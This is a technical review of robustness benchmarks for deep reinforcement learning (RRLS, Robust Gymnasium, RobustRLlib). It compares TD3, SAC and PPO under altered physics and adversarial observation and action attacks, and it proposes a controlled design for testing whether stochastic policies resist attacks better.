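Suppose a floor's friction can be set to ten levels. A tester can run a walker at each level and report either the average return or the lowest. An attacker who could reset the friction at every step would have ten choices at each of 1,000 steps. One option is to keep the worst level throughout, so the strongest such attack does at least as much harm as the worst fixed level. A good result at that level therefore does not prove that the walker is robust against an attack.

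Robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to shifts either. An observation budget of 0.05 covers small errors in the readings, while doubling the torso mass changes how the body responds to every torque.

### RRLS: five TD3-based methods on altered bodies

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, provide six simulated tasks with adjustable masses, friction and external forces. They tested five methods on five of the tasks. All five use TD3 as the base learner, with the same network design, five million training steps and ten seeds, so every policy is deterministic:

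- TD3 trains only on the ordinary body.
- Domain randomisation draws new physics at random from the tested ranges for every episode.
- M2TD3 trains an adversary that picks the most harmful physics from those ranges. Its critic receives the physical values as an additional input.
- RARL trains an adversary that disturbs the body, in its original form by pushing on it.
- NR-MDP trains an adversary that blends its own actions into the policy's, as in the 2019 work on action attacks.

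The main tests vary three properties at once. For the walker, these are friction (0.1 to 4.0, normally 0.7), torso mass (0.1 to 5.0, normally 3.53) and thigh mass (0.1 to 6.0, normally 3.93). The physics stays constant within an episode. The scores come from a grid:

1. Space several values evenly over each range and combine them. Ten values for each of three properties would give 1,000 different bodies.
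2. Run the policy for five episodes on each body and average the returns.
3. Take the mean over all bodies as the average score and the lowest result as the worst-case score.
4. Average each score over the ten training seeds.

To combine tasks, Zouitine and colleagues rescale a score v so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1:

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

| Method | Walker, average | Walker, worst case | Five tasks, average (scaled) | Five tasks, worst case (scaled) |
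|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2965 | 114 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 4611 | 1318 | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 4311 | 2214 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 2493 | 360 | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | 1501 | 16 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation has the best average and M2TD3 the best worst case, as their training objectives would suggest. On the walker, M2TD3's lead of 896 in the worst case has a standard error of about 490, so it could be chance. On the ant, its lead of 2,303 has a standard error of about 240. RARL beats plain TD3 in the worst case but loses to it on average. (The paper's text names the half-cheetah, the hopper and the walker as the tasks where RARL beats domain randomisation in the worst case. Its table shows the opposite on all five tasks.)

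The scaled averages depend heavily on one task, in which a humanoid has to stand up. TD3 and M2TD3 differ there by 7,324 points in the worst case, with a standard error of about 9,300. Scaling divides scores by this uncertain gap, which gives NR-MDP a score of −2.22 on the task. Without this task, NR-MDP's worst-case average would be about −0.18 instead of −0.58.

Plain TD3 also has a harder test than the methods that train on the tested ranges. The tests vary the hopper's torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0, but the default mass is 3.53, so TD3 never runs on the body it learned to control. The result tables leave out returns on the default bodies, so readers cannot tell how much the altered physics lowered returns.

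None of these scores was measured under a deliberate attack on the finished policy. A separate test ran the RARL and NR-MDP policies against the adversaries they had trained with. The NR-MDP walker earned 5,170 against an adversary that interfered with its actions, but only 16 on the worst altered body. Because that adversary was not newly trained to break the finished policy, 5,170 may overstate the policy's resistance to action attacks. Still, the contrast shows that a policy's return under one kind of disturbance can be a poor guide to its return under another. The low return on altered bodies also differs from the result of Tessler and colleagues, whose NR-MDP version of DDPG beat ordinary DDPG on most tasks with altered masses, but RRLS uses a different base learner and varies three properties at once.

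### Robust-Gymnasium: disturbance during and after training

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, extend the range of disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and physics. Their benchmark, presented at the ICLR conference, contains more than 60 tasks. A user can apply a disturbance at every step, at intervals or once per episode, and can choose between two experimental designs:

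| Design | During training | During testing | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-training | disturbed | disturbed | how well the learner copes with a known type of disturbance |
| Post-training | undisturbed | disturbed | how well a finished policy tolerates a surprise |

A learner that trains with noise can adapt to it, so a good in-training result may reflect successful learning more than tolerance of new conditions. Adding noise only after training is closer to the attack tests in which a fixed policy is attacked only after training.

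The main tests of standard learners use PPO and SAC, both stochastic, on the half-cheetah. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. PPO's return fell as the noise increased, and it fell faster when the policy had trained without noise. SAC's return also fell under disturbance. Gu and colleagues present these results as curves from three seeds, without a table of returns. They call the noise an "attack", although it was not chosen to harm the policy.

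The settings make a comparison between PPO and SAC unreliable. SAC's replay buffer held only 4,096 steps, so it discarded nearly all old experience, while most SAC policies in RobustRLlib used one of a million steps.

Rewards need separate treatment because a trained policy does not use them to choose actions. Changing the reward after training can change the measured score but not the behaviour. Gu and colleagues trained PPO with noisy rewards and then tested it without noise, which they also label "post-training". They suggest that the noise may improve the final policy, but three seeds are weak evidence for that.

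The only deliberate attack on a standard learner uses a large language model. The model receives PPO's current observation on the ant task and the last two rewards, and must return slightly altered readings. These did more harm than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. The comparison noise is unusual because it is always positive and shifts every reading upwards by 0.5 on average. The language model also receives no information about the policy's weights, and the printed example code passes on its output without checking the size of the change. The attack is therefore hard to compare with one that has a fixed ε. The software accepts other attack algorithms, including learned attackers, but the paper does not test them on PPO or SAC.

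### What RobustRLlib tests

RobustRLlib, published in October 2026, puts many existing defences into one library. Chen and colleagues include 17 robust methods, two of which also enforce safety limits, and six standard learners. Some train online, by interacting with a simulator, and others train offline, from a fixed dataset. The standard tests run five seeds of each method on 20 paired episodes per condition. Pairing means that all policies use the same evaluation seed, so one method is less likely to benefit from easier starting states.

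The benchmark has 273 perturbation configurations, each of which is one disturbance at one strength on one task. Their descriptions make it possible to count the deliberate attacks:

| Group of tests | Configurations | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Main grid: six online and six offline tasks | 220 | 8, all on actions |
| One type of disturbance at a time, on the hopper | 44 | 8, of which 4 on observations |
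| Single and combined disturbances on the hopper and an object-pushing arm | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 273 | 16 |

Deliberate attacks make up about 6% of the configurations, and observation attacks only 1.5%. The rest of the main grid changes physical properties, such as gravity, body shape, motor strength, friction and wind. The smaller groups add noise, delays and pushes. RobustRLlib therefore tests robustness to environmental shifts far more thoroughly than to attacks.

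The attacks are also fairly simple. Attacks on actions follow fixed rules, such as weakening the chosen action, rotating it or removing the part that moves the body towards its goal. Attacks on observations use MAD, which had little effect on the undefended PPO walker in 2020. RobustRLlib has no test in which a new attacker trains against each finished policy.

### The scaled score and the four levels

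RobustRLlib first scales each return between the task's two reference returns. It then averages the scaled returns over the configurations of each physical property, then over the properties of each task, and finally over the tasks. Every task therefore has the same weight, but configurations can have different weights. The walker is one of six online tasks and has three properties, including gravity, which has eight settings, so each gravity setting has a weight of 1/144. One setting of motor strength on a robot arm has a weight of 1/48.

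The configurations fall into four levels, Q1 to Q4, according to their distance from normal conditions:

| Task and disturbance | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: gravity, change from normal | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
| Robot arm: motor strength, relative to normal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Online maze: action attack | weaken | remove goal direction | remove more of it | rotate by 70° |
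| Offline maze: action attack | remove goal direction | rotate | rotate by 90° | weaken |

The levels make sense for gravity but are less clear elsewhere. The arm has a tenth of its normal strength at Q3 and twice that normal strength at Q4, though the weaker arm may well be harder to control. Weakening the action counts as the mildest attack in the online maze and the strongest in the offline one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the action attacks have no single measure of distance from normal.

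On average across the main grid, robust methods score 10.3 points higher than standard learners at Q1 and 5.1 points higher at Q4. On the walker's scale, these gaps correspond to differences in return of about 470 and 230. Both groups' scores fall as the disturbances grow.

A smaller gap in points need not mean that the defences protect a smaller share of the return. If the robust methods scored 80 and the standard ones 70, and a disturbance halved both scores, the gap would fall from 10 to 5 even though both groups had lost the same proportion. One robust method, DR-SAC (SAC with domain randomisation), also has an advantage at Q1, the mildest level. On the walker, the hopper and the half-cheetah, it trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, which is exactly the range that Q1 covers on those tasks.

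### Gain over the base learner and gain over the average

A defence can beat the average standard learner simply because its own base learner is good. Suppose that a base learner scores 60, its defended version scores 62, and standard learners average 50. The defended policy is 12 points above the average, but the defence added only two. In general, for a single method:

gain over the average = gain over the base learner + (base learner's score − average standard score)

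Chen and colleagues report both gains for five families of methods. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| Family | Gain over own base learner | Gain over average standard learner |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule or its inputs | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, disturbs the simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule or its inputs | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
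| Offline, changes the training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The clearest example is the last family, whose three methods all use implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline learner that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from its dataset. The family scores 9.8 points above the average standard learner but 2.5 points above IQL, so IQL itself must score about 7.3 points above that average and accounts for roughly three quarters of the family's apparent advantage. The interval for the remaining 2.5 points includes zero.

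The two columns do not always cover the same methods, because some methods have no matching base learner in the benchmark. In the third row, the gain over the base comes from one method, a version of ATLA that uses IQL. IQL scores 7.3 points above the average standard learner, which would put this method about 11 points above that average. The family's three methods together average only 2.9 points above the standard learners, so the other two must average about one point below them.

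The average standard learner is a poor reference, particularly for online methods. It combines two online learners, PPO and SAC, with four offline ones, and the online and offline tasks are partly different, so an online method driving a racing car is partly compared with an offline learner opening a door. The gain over the base learner avoids this problem because both policies face the same conditions.

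Even a method's gain over its base learner can partly reflect longer training. PPO and most PPO-based methods trained for two million steps, while ATLA and its stronger version, ATLA-SA, trained for about five million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference from the original ATLA work. But they found that PPO still improved between one and two million steps, so some of ATLA's gain may come from the extra training. SAC and the SAC-based methods all trained for one million steps, which makes DR-SAC's gain over SAC easier to interpret.

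### Which method leads on which disturbance

To separate the types of disturbance, Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust methods and two standard learners on the hopper under 22 settings, once online and once offline. Among the online methods, ATLA-SA-PPO, the version of ATLA with memory and a smoothing penalty, performed best under observation and action shifts. DR-SAC performed best under changed dynamics (physics) and delayed execution.

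ATLA-SA is designed for false observations and domain randomisation for changed physics. Each ranks first on its intended target, but also on another type of disturbance. RARL is also designed for changed physics but does not rank first on it. Among the offline methods, the top performer varies with the type of shift. A method's stated target therefore suggests where it will be strong but does not reliably predict it.

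ATLA-SA-PPO's lead on observation shifts is weak evidence of robustness against attacks. Three of the five observation settings are random noise, and the other two are MAD attacks with ε = 0.02 and 0.05. ATLA-SA was trained on the hopper with ε = 0.075, so if the units match, the test attacks were weaker than those in training. ATLA-SA's smoothing penalty also suppresses the change in output that MAD is designed to produce.

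It is unclear how MAD worked on this policy. The benchmark's attack needs a feed-forward network, which reacts only to the current observation, but on the hopper ATLA-SA uses a network with memory of the last 100 steps. The paper does not explain whether the researchers adapted the attack or left those results out of the average.

One of the five action settings may favour PPO-based methods. It subtracts up to 0.2 from the policy's command before the program clips it to the permitted range. PPO's Gaussian policy can output commands outside that range. If it outputs 1.5 where the limit is 1, subtracting 0.2 leaves 1.3, which the program still clips to 1, so the attack has no effect. SAC normally keeps its commands within the range, so the same subtraction would change the executed action.

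Combined disturbances were much harder. Chen and colleagues tested the hopper with altered friction, masses and motor strength, 119-newton pushes, noisy torques and a delay of one or two steps. ATLA-SA-PPO and the strongest offline robust method both fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Of the individual disturbances, changed physics lowered the score most, and delay alone removed about two thirds of it. On the object-pushing arm, changed physics again lowered the score most, followed by moving the goal, which removed about a quarter of it.

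A policy can also score well while behaving dangerously. In a separate test, a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered physics and longer delays. PPO with domain randomisation succeeded in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the joint-strain limit in every episode. SPiDR-PPO, which penalises uncertain safety outcomes during training, had the same success rate and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes. Both methods used the same base learner and number of main training steps, so this comparison is better controlled than most in the main grid.

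### TD3 in RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib includes TD3 only as TD3+BC, one of the four standard offline learners, whereas PPO trains online. None of the 17 robust methods uses TD3 or TD3+BC as its base learner, so the benchmark cannot show how much a defence improves TD3.

RRLS has the opposite gap, since all its policies use TD3 rather than PPO. Combining the two benchmarks would not fill this gap, because their walkers face different ranges of physics, RRLS trains for five million steps, and their scaled scores use different reference returns. A direct comparison would need to test online TD3 and PPO policies on the same altered bodies, using both mean and sampled actions for PPO.

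## What a fair comparison has to control

The published tests differ too much for anyone to combine their results into one ranking of policies. The table lists the main tests that include a deliberate attacker. "Not split" means the main results give one return per attack, without separating mean from sampled actions.

| Test | Base learners | Action at test time | Attack channel | ε and its unit | Strongest attacker | Trained policies per method | Headline score |
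|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | PPO, DDPG | DDPG fixed, PPO not split | observations | ℓ∞ on rescaled readings, 0.05–0.075 for PPO and 0.05–1.5 for DDPG | heuristic, often RS | PPO: one, plus a separate check on at least 15; DDPG: median of 11 | lowest return over five attacks |
| Xiong and colleagues, 2022 | TD3, PPO | TD3 fixed, PPO not split | observations | 0.075–0.15 on observations | learned, trained against policy and filter | public TD3 policies, their own PPO policies | return under each attack |
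| Nguyen and colleagues, 2024 | TD3+BC | fixed | observations | 0.05 on observations | heuristic, with a new critic | 5 | interquartile mean of scaled scores |
| Nie and colleagues, 2025 | TD3, PPO | TD3 fixed, PPO not reported | actions | ℓ∞, 0.15–0.2 on torques from −1 to 1 | critic trained by attacking the victim | at least 10 | mean return under each attack |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | PPO, SAC | not split | observations | ℓ∞, 0.05–0.15 in the victim's own scaling | learned | median of 8 | lowest return over eight attacks |
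| Mohan and colleagues, 2026 | DQN, PPO, SAC | DQN fixed, others not split | observations | 0–0.05, ℓ∞ for discrete actions and ℓ2 for continuous ones | heuristic, unaware of the filter | 1 | normalised AUC-ε |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | PPO, SAC, TD3+BC and others | not split | mostly physics, some actions and observations | ℓ∞, 0.02–0.05 on observations; no common unit for actions | MAD and fixed rules | 5 | scaled score averaged over conditions |

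Only two of these tests attack both TD3 and PPO. Tasks with the same name can also differ between tests. The ant has 27 readings in the action attacks by Nie and colleagues but 111 in the observation attacks by Nakanishi and colleagues.

### Why TD3 against PPO is a poor test of determinism

A gap between TD3 and PPO under attack could come from several differences other than determinism.

TD3 and PPO reuse data differently. With the settings that Nie and colleagues list, TD3 draws 256 stored steps after almost every new one, so over a million steps it uses each step about 250 times on average. PPO collects 2,048 steps, trains on them ten times and discards them. TD3 therefore learns from states that many older policies visited, while PPO learns only from states that its recent policies reached. The two networks may respond differently to a false observation simply because one was trained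 on similar readings.

Only TD3 leaves Q critics behind for an attacker to use, so a tester should train a new attack critic for every victim.

Exploration during training may act as a defence. TD3 explored with a standard deviation of 0.1 per torque in the action-attack tests, while the ATLA policies in RobustRLlib, which use PPO, start training with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the hopper and the walker. A policy that learned to walk despite large random errors in its actions may tolerate an action attack better, even if it applies its mean action in the test. Extra action noise in training did raise TD3's return under the strongest attack on three of four tasks.

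No choice of training length is neutral. Chen and colleagues gave PPO twice as many steps as SAC because PPO usually needs more experience to reach a similar level. On the walker, PPO's two million steps took 0.80 hours and SAC's one million took 1.60, so PPO could have trained for about four million steps in the time SAC took. A tester can avoid choosing between equal steps and equal time by saving each policy at several points in training and plotting its return under attack against both steps and hours.

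The same benchmark uses two hidden layers of 64 neurons each for PPO and two of 256 for SAC. On the walker, the larger network has about 13 times as many weights. This difference matters because larger networks had more unsafe inputs in the verification test by Corsi and colleagues. A fair test would give all actors the same hidden layers.

Clean return is the hardest difference to remove because it results from training. One option is to compare policies at the point where their clean returns match. Nie and colleagues found that their defence, OA-TD3, reached TD3's final clean return on the walker after 501,000 of its million steps, but they did not report how those half-trained policies performed under attack. Matching also compares a finished policy with an unfinished one, so it works best as an addition to the comparison of fully trained policies.

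### What other comparisons isolate

| Comparison | The same for both | Still different | What a gap would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 against SAC with its mean action | replay buffer, two Q critics, fixed action in the test | entropy bonus, exploration, timing of actor updates | the combined effect of SAC's stochastic training |
| SAC against PPO, both with mean actions | stochastic training, fixed action in the test | data reuse, critic, entropy bonus, training length | the effect of the learner, and nothing about determinism |
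| One SAC or PPO policy, mean against sampled actions | all weights and all training | randomness in the test, clean return | the effect of sampling |
| One TD3 policy, with and without action noise | all weights and all training | randomness in the test, clean return | the effect of noise added after training |

Comparing TD3 with a sampled SAC policy would mix the effects in the first and third rows. If SAC did better, the cause could be its training, its sampling or both.

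The comparison of mean and sampled actions is the cleanest of the four, but no published experiment seems to include it under attack. Haarnoja et al. compared the two modes only without an attacker, and Sun et al. attacked their PPO walkers only in deterministic mode.

The last two rows are most useful together. If sampling raises SAC's return under attack by 300 and noise of the same size raises TD3's by 300, any random disturbance seems to be enough to produce the gain. If the noise does not raise TD3's return, the benefit depends on how SAC learned to spread its actions.

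The noise has to match the variation in the actions the body receives, so the tester should measure the spread of actions after clipping. If a PPO policy's mean torque lies well outside the permitted range, clipping turns nearly every sampled action into the same one.

### How to attack a policy that samples

An attacker who lowers the critic's estimate for the mean action may choose the wrong false observation. The better target is the average estimate over the actions that the policy might draw:

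average over k of Q( s, μ(ŝ) + σ(ŝ) · z_k )

Here s is the true state, ŝ is the false observation, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the policy outputs, and each z_k is a draw from a standard Gaussian. SAC also squeezes the result into the permitted range, and the attacker has to include this step in the calculation. The attacker computes the gradient for every draw and averages the gradients before each PGD step.

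An invented example shows the difference. A wrong torque costs 400 times the square of the error, and the attacker can choose between two false observations:

| False observation | Shift of the mean | σ | Loss if the policy applied its mean | Average loss over draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 36 | 40 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 16 | 80 |

An attacker who looks only at the mean picks A, although B does twice as much harm. This matters for SAC, whose network outputs a new σ for every observation. PPO usually uses one σ per torque for all observations, and in that case the attack on the mean would have picked the more harmful observation in this example.

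Averaging the gradient over too few draws weakens the attack. Suppose the gradient for one reading averages 1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 2. A single draw then has the wrong sign about 31% of the time, which makes PGD push the reading in the wrong direction. The average of 16 draws has the wrong sign about 2% of the time.

If the policy samples in the test, it must also sample while a learned attacker trains against it.

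The paper should also state whether the attacker sees the drawn action. In an observation attack, the policy draws its action after the attacker has changed the observation, so the attacker can't know the action without predicting the random number generator. In an action attack, the attacker can act before or after the draw, and the order can determine whether randomness helps at all. Testing both orders is safest. On the walker, an attacker network that sees the draw would take 23 inputs (the 17 readings and the six torques).

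Sampling actions adds variation between episodes, so the tester needs more episodes. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 600 from the starting state and 800 from the sampled actions. With 200 episodes from 200 different starting states, the standard error of the average return is 71. With 50 starting states and four episodes from each, it is 102. Repeating starting states helps to separate the two sources of variation, but using new ones gives a more precise average.

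### Equal attackers

Every victim should face the same types of attack, the same number of attacker training runs, the same number of steps and the same search over attacker settings. Nakanishi and colleagues come close by testing each victim against eight types of attack.

Attackers trained for the same number of steps can still differ in strength. A stochastic policy gives its attacker noisier rewards, so the attacker may learn more slowly, and the policy then looks robust because its attacker is undertrained. To check this, a tester can double the attacker's training for a few deterministic and a few stochastic victims. If the victims' returns keep falling in one group but not the other, all attackers need more training.

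Taking the lowest result over many attacks creates a further bias. Suppose all attacks on a policy are equally strong and the true average return is 2,000. The tester runs 20 episodes per attack and reports the lowest average. Assuming independent, normally distributed errors, the expected report is:

| Attacks tried | Returns vary by 200 | Returns vary by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 2000 |
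| 2 | 1975 | 1874 |
| 8 | 1936 | 1682 |
| 70 | 1894 | 1470 |

If each policy is scored by its lowest measured return across several attackers, the policy with more variable returns looks weaker, even when both face the same number of attackers. This will often be the stochastic policy. Retesting the selected attacker on fresh episodes removes this error, but a search over more attackers can still find a stronger one, so the number of attackers has to be the same for both policies.

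The attack budget ε also has to allow the same physical error for every victim, so it can't depend on how each policy scales its readings. A tester can fix one scale per reading for all victims, based on either the pooled clean episodes of all policies or the accuracy of a real sensor. One of the random-noise settings in RobustRLlib already scales each reading by a reference spread, and an attack budget could do the same.

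### Which policies to test, and how to tune them

Chen and colleagues test the final checkpoint of nearly every method, meaning the network at the end of training. One offline method, RFQI, keeps its original rule of using the best checkpoint, which gives it an advantage. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each evaluation has a standard error of 150, the highest score will be about 280 too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on fresh episodes removes this bias, but if the checkpoints really differ, the method still benefits from choosing among 20.

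Choosing the checkpoint by its return under attack is worse, because the test attack then becomes part of training. Final checkpoints avoid both problems.

Testing only the median seed saves a lot of attacker training but hides failures such as VALT-SOFT's two poor runs in eight on the ant. Someone who trains a single policy would have a one-in-four chance of getting a run that poor. A tester can show such failures by attacking every seed and plotting one point per policy.

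Tuning a defence against the test attack gives it another advantage, because the researcher will tend to pick settings that suit that attack. Nie and colleagues varied the weight ω, which balances clean return against return under attack. A value of 0.6 did better against weak attacks such as random changes, and 0.4 did better against Min-OA-Q. They also varied the training budget ε for policies tested at ε = 0.2. A smaller training budget helped more against weak attacks, and a larger one helped more against strong attacks.

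A cleaner procedure tunes the defence using training seeds and a type of attacker that the final test doesn't use, then fixes all settings before that test. The undefended learner needs the same number of tuning trials. Otherwise the defended learner may do better only because it was tuned more.

### A design with 60 trained policies

The following design compares TD3, SAC and PPO, each with and without one defence. It uses 10 seeds for each of the six combinations and runs every policy in two modes.

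| Learner | Trained policies | Victims in two modes | Trainings with two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| SAC | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| PPO | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Total per task | 60 | 120 | 240 |

A smoothing penalty is a good choice of defence because researchers have already used versions of it with PPO, DDPG and SAC. All three learners should be penalised in the same way for the distance between mean actions, because SAC and PPO could lower a KL penalty just by making their actions more random.

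The test on one body would go like this:

1. Fix the version of the task, the actor network, the scale of each reading and the budgets.
2. Tune the three learners and their defended versions on spare seeds, with an attack that the final test does not use.
3. Train the 60 policies and keep every final checkpoint, including the failures.
4. Measure how widely the executed actions of the sampled SAC policies spread for each torque. Add Gaussian noise of that size to TD3's actions in its second mode.
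5. Train two SA-RL attackers against each of the 120 victims, one with PPO and one with SAC. Add the heuristic attacks, with averaged gradients for victims that sample.
6. Pick the most harmful attack on each victim with one set of episodes, and measure its return on at least 200 new ones.
7. Average the episodes for each policy before comparing groups of policies.

In step 4, noise that matches SAC may not match PPO, whose actions can vary more or less than SAC's. A third mode for TD3 would solve this but would add 40 attacker training runs.

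RobustRLlib reports that training an ordinary policy takes 0.8 hours with PPO and 1.6 with SAC. If attackers take as long to train, the 240 attackers need 288 hours on one H100 graphics processor. If TD3 takes as long as SAC and the defence doubles the training time, the 60 policies need another 120 hours. Repeating this for four bodies would take about 1,600 hours in total, or 68 days on one processor. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure would be higher because it leaves out tuning and the time needed to run the victim's network at every step of the attacker's training.

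### What 10 seeds can detect

The number of trained policies limits the precision of most comparisons, however many episodes the tester runs. On the walker, Nie and colleagues report standard errors of 281 for TD3 and 425 for PPO under the strongest attack. If each figure comes from ten policies, the standard deviations between policies were about 890 and 1,340. The table below assumes a standard deviation of 1,000 between policies. It also assumes, as a guess, that the effect of sampling varies by 400 from one policy to the next.

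| Question | Comparison | 95% interval around the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does sampling protect SAC? | sampled minus mean, same 10 policies | ±286 |
| Does noise protect TD3? | with minus without noise, same 10 policies | ±286 |
| Does SAC's training protect a policy that then acts deterministically? | 10 SAC policies against 10 TD3 policies | ±940 |
| Does the defence help TD3 more than PPO? | gain for TD3 minus gain for PPO, 40 policies | ±1,283 |

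Comparing two modes of the same policy is much more precise because each policy serves as its own reference. Whether a defence helps one algorithm more than another is the hardest question, because answering it means subtracting one uncertain gain from another. If a defence helped TD3 by 1,000 points more than it helped PPO, the difference could easily go undetected. Giving the defended and undefended runs the same random seed would not help much, because their training soon diverges.

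Researchers should name their main question before the test, because with five independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is about 23%.

### What to cut when 240 attackers are too many

| Cut | Attacker trainings left | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop TD3's noisy mode | 200 | the check on whether any random noise would do |
| Drop PPO | 160 | all results for the most different learner |
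| Train both attackers on three seeds per group, then only the stronger one on the other seven | 156 | weaknesses that only the dropped attacker would find |
| Drop the defence | 120 | any result about defences |
| Use five seeds | 120 | precision, and many rare failures |
| Use one attacker throughout | 120 | protection against a ranking that depends on the attacker |
| Train attackers only on policies without sampling or noise | 120 | a fair test of sampling |

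Using five seeds instead of ten widens the interval for the difference between SAC and TD3 from ±940 to about ±1,460. If 20% of training runs fail, 33% of tests with five seeds will include no failed runs, compared with 11% of tests with ten.

Using one attacker throughout is risky, as the reversed ranking of Robust-PPO on the walker showed. Screening both attackers on three seeds is safer and still saves a third of the work, but it assumes that policies from the same group have the same weaknesses.

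The last cut in the table most distorts the comparison between deterministic and stochastic policies. An attacker trained on the victim's mean action has never trained against its random draws, so it will probably do less harm once the victim samples. Sampling would then look protective even if a properly trained attacker could overcome it. A better shortcut is to start each sampled-mode attacker from the weights of the mean-action attacker and train it further until the victim's return stops falling.

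If only a small test is possible, TD3 and SAC without a defence make the best pair. Testing ten seeds of each in two modes requires 20 policies and 80 attacker trainings, or about 130 hours per body on the assumptions above. This test could show whether sampling protects SAC and whether the same amount of noise protects TD3. It would not cover PPO, which could be added later under the same protocol.
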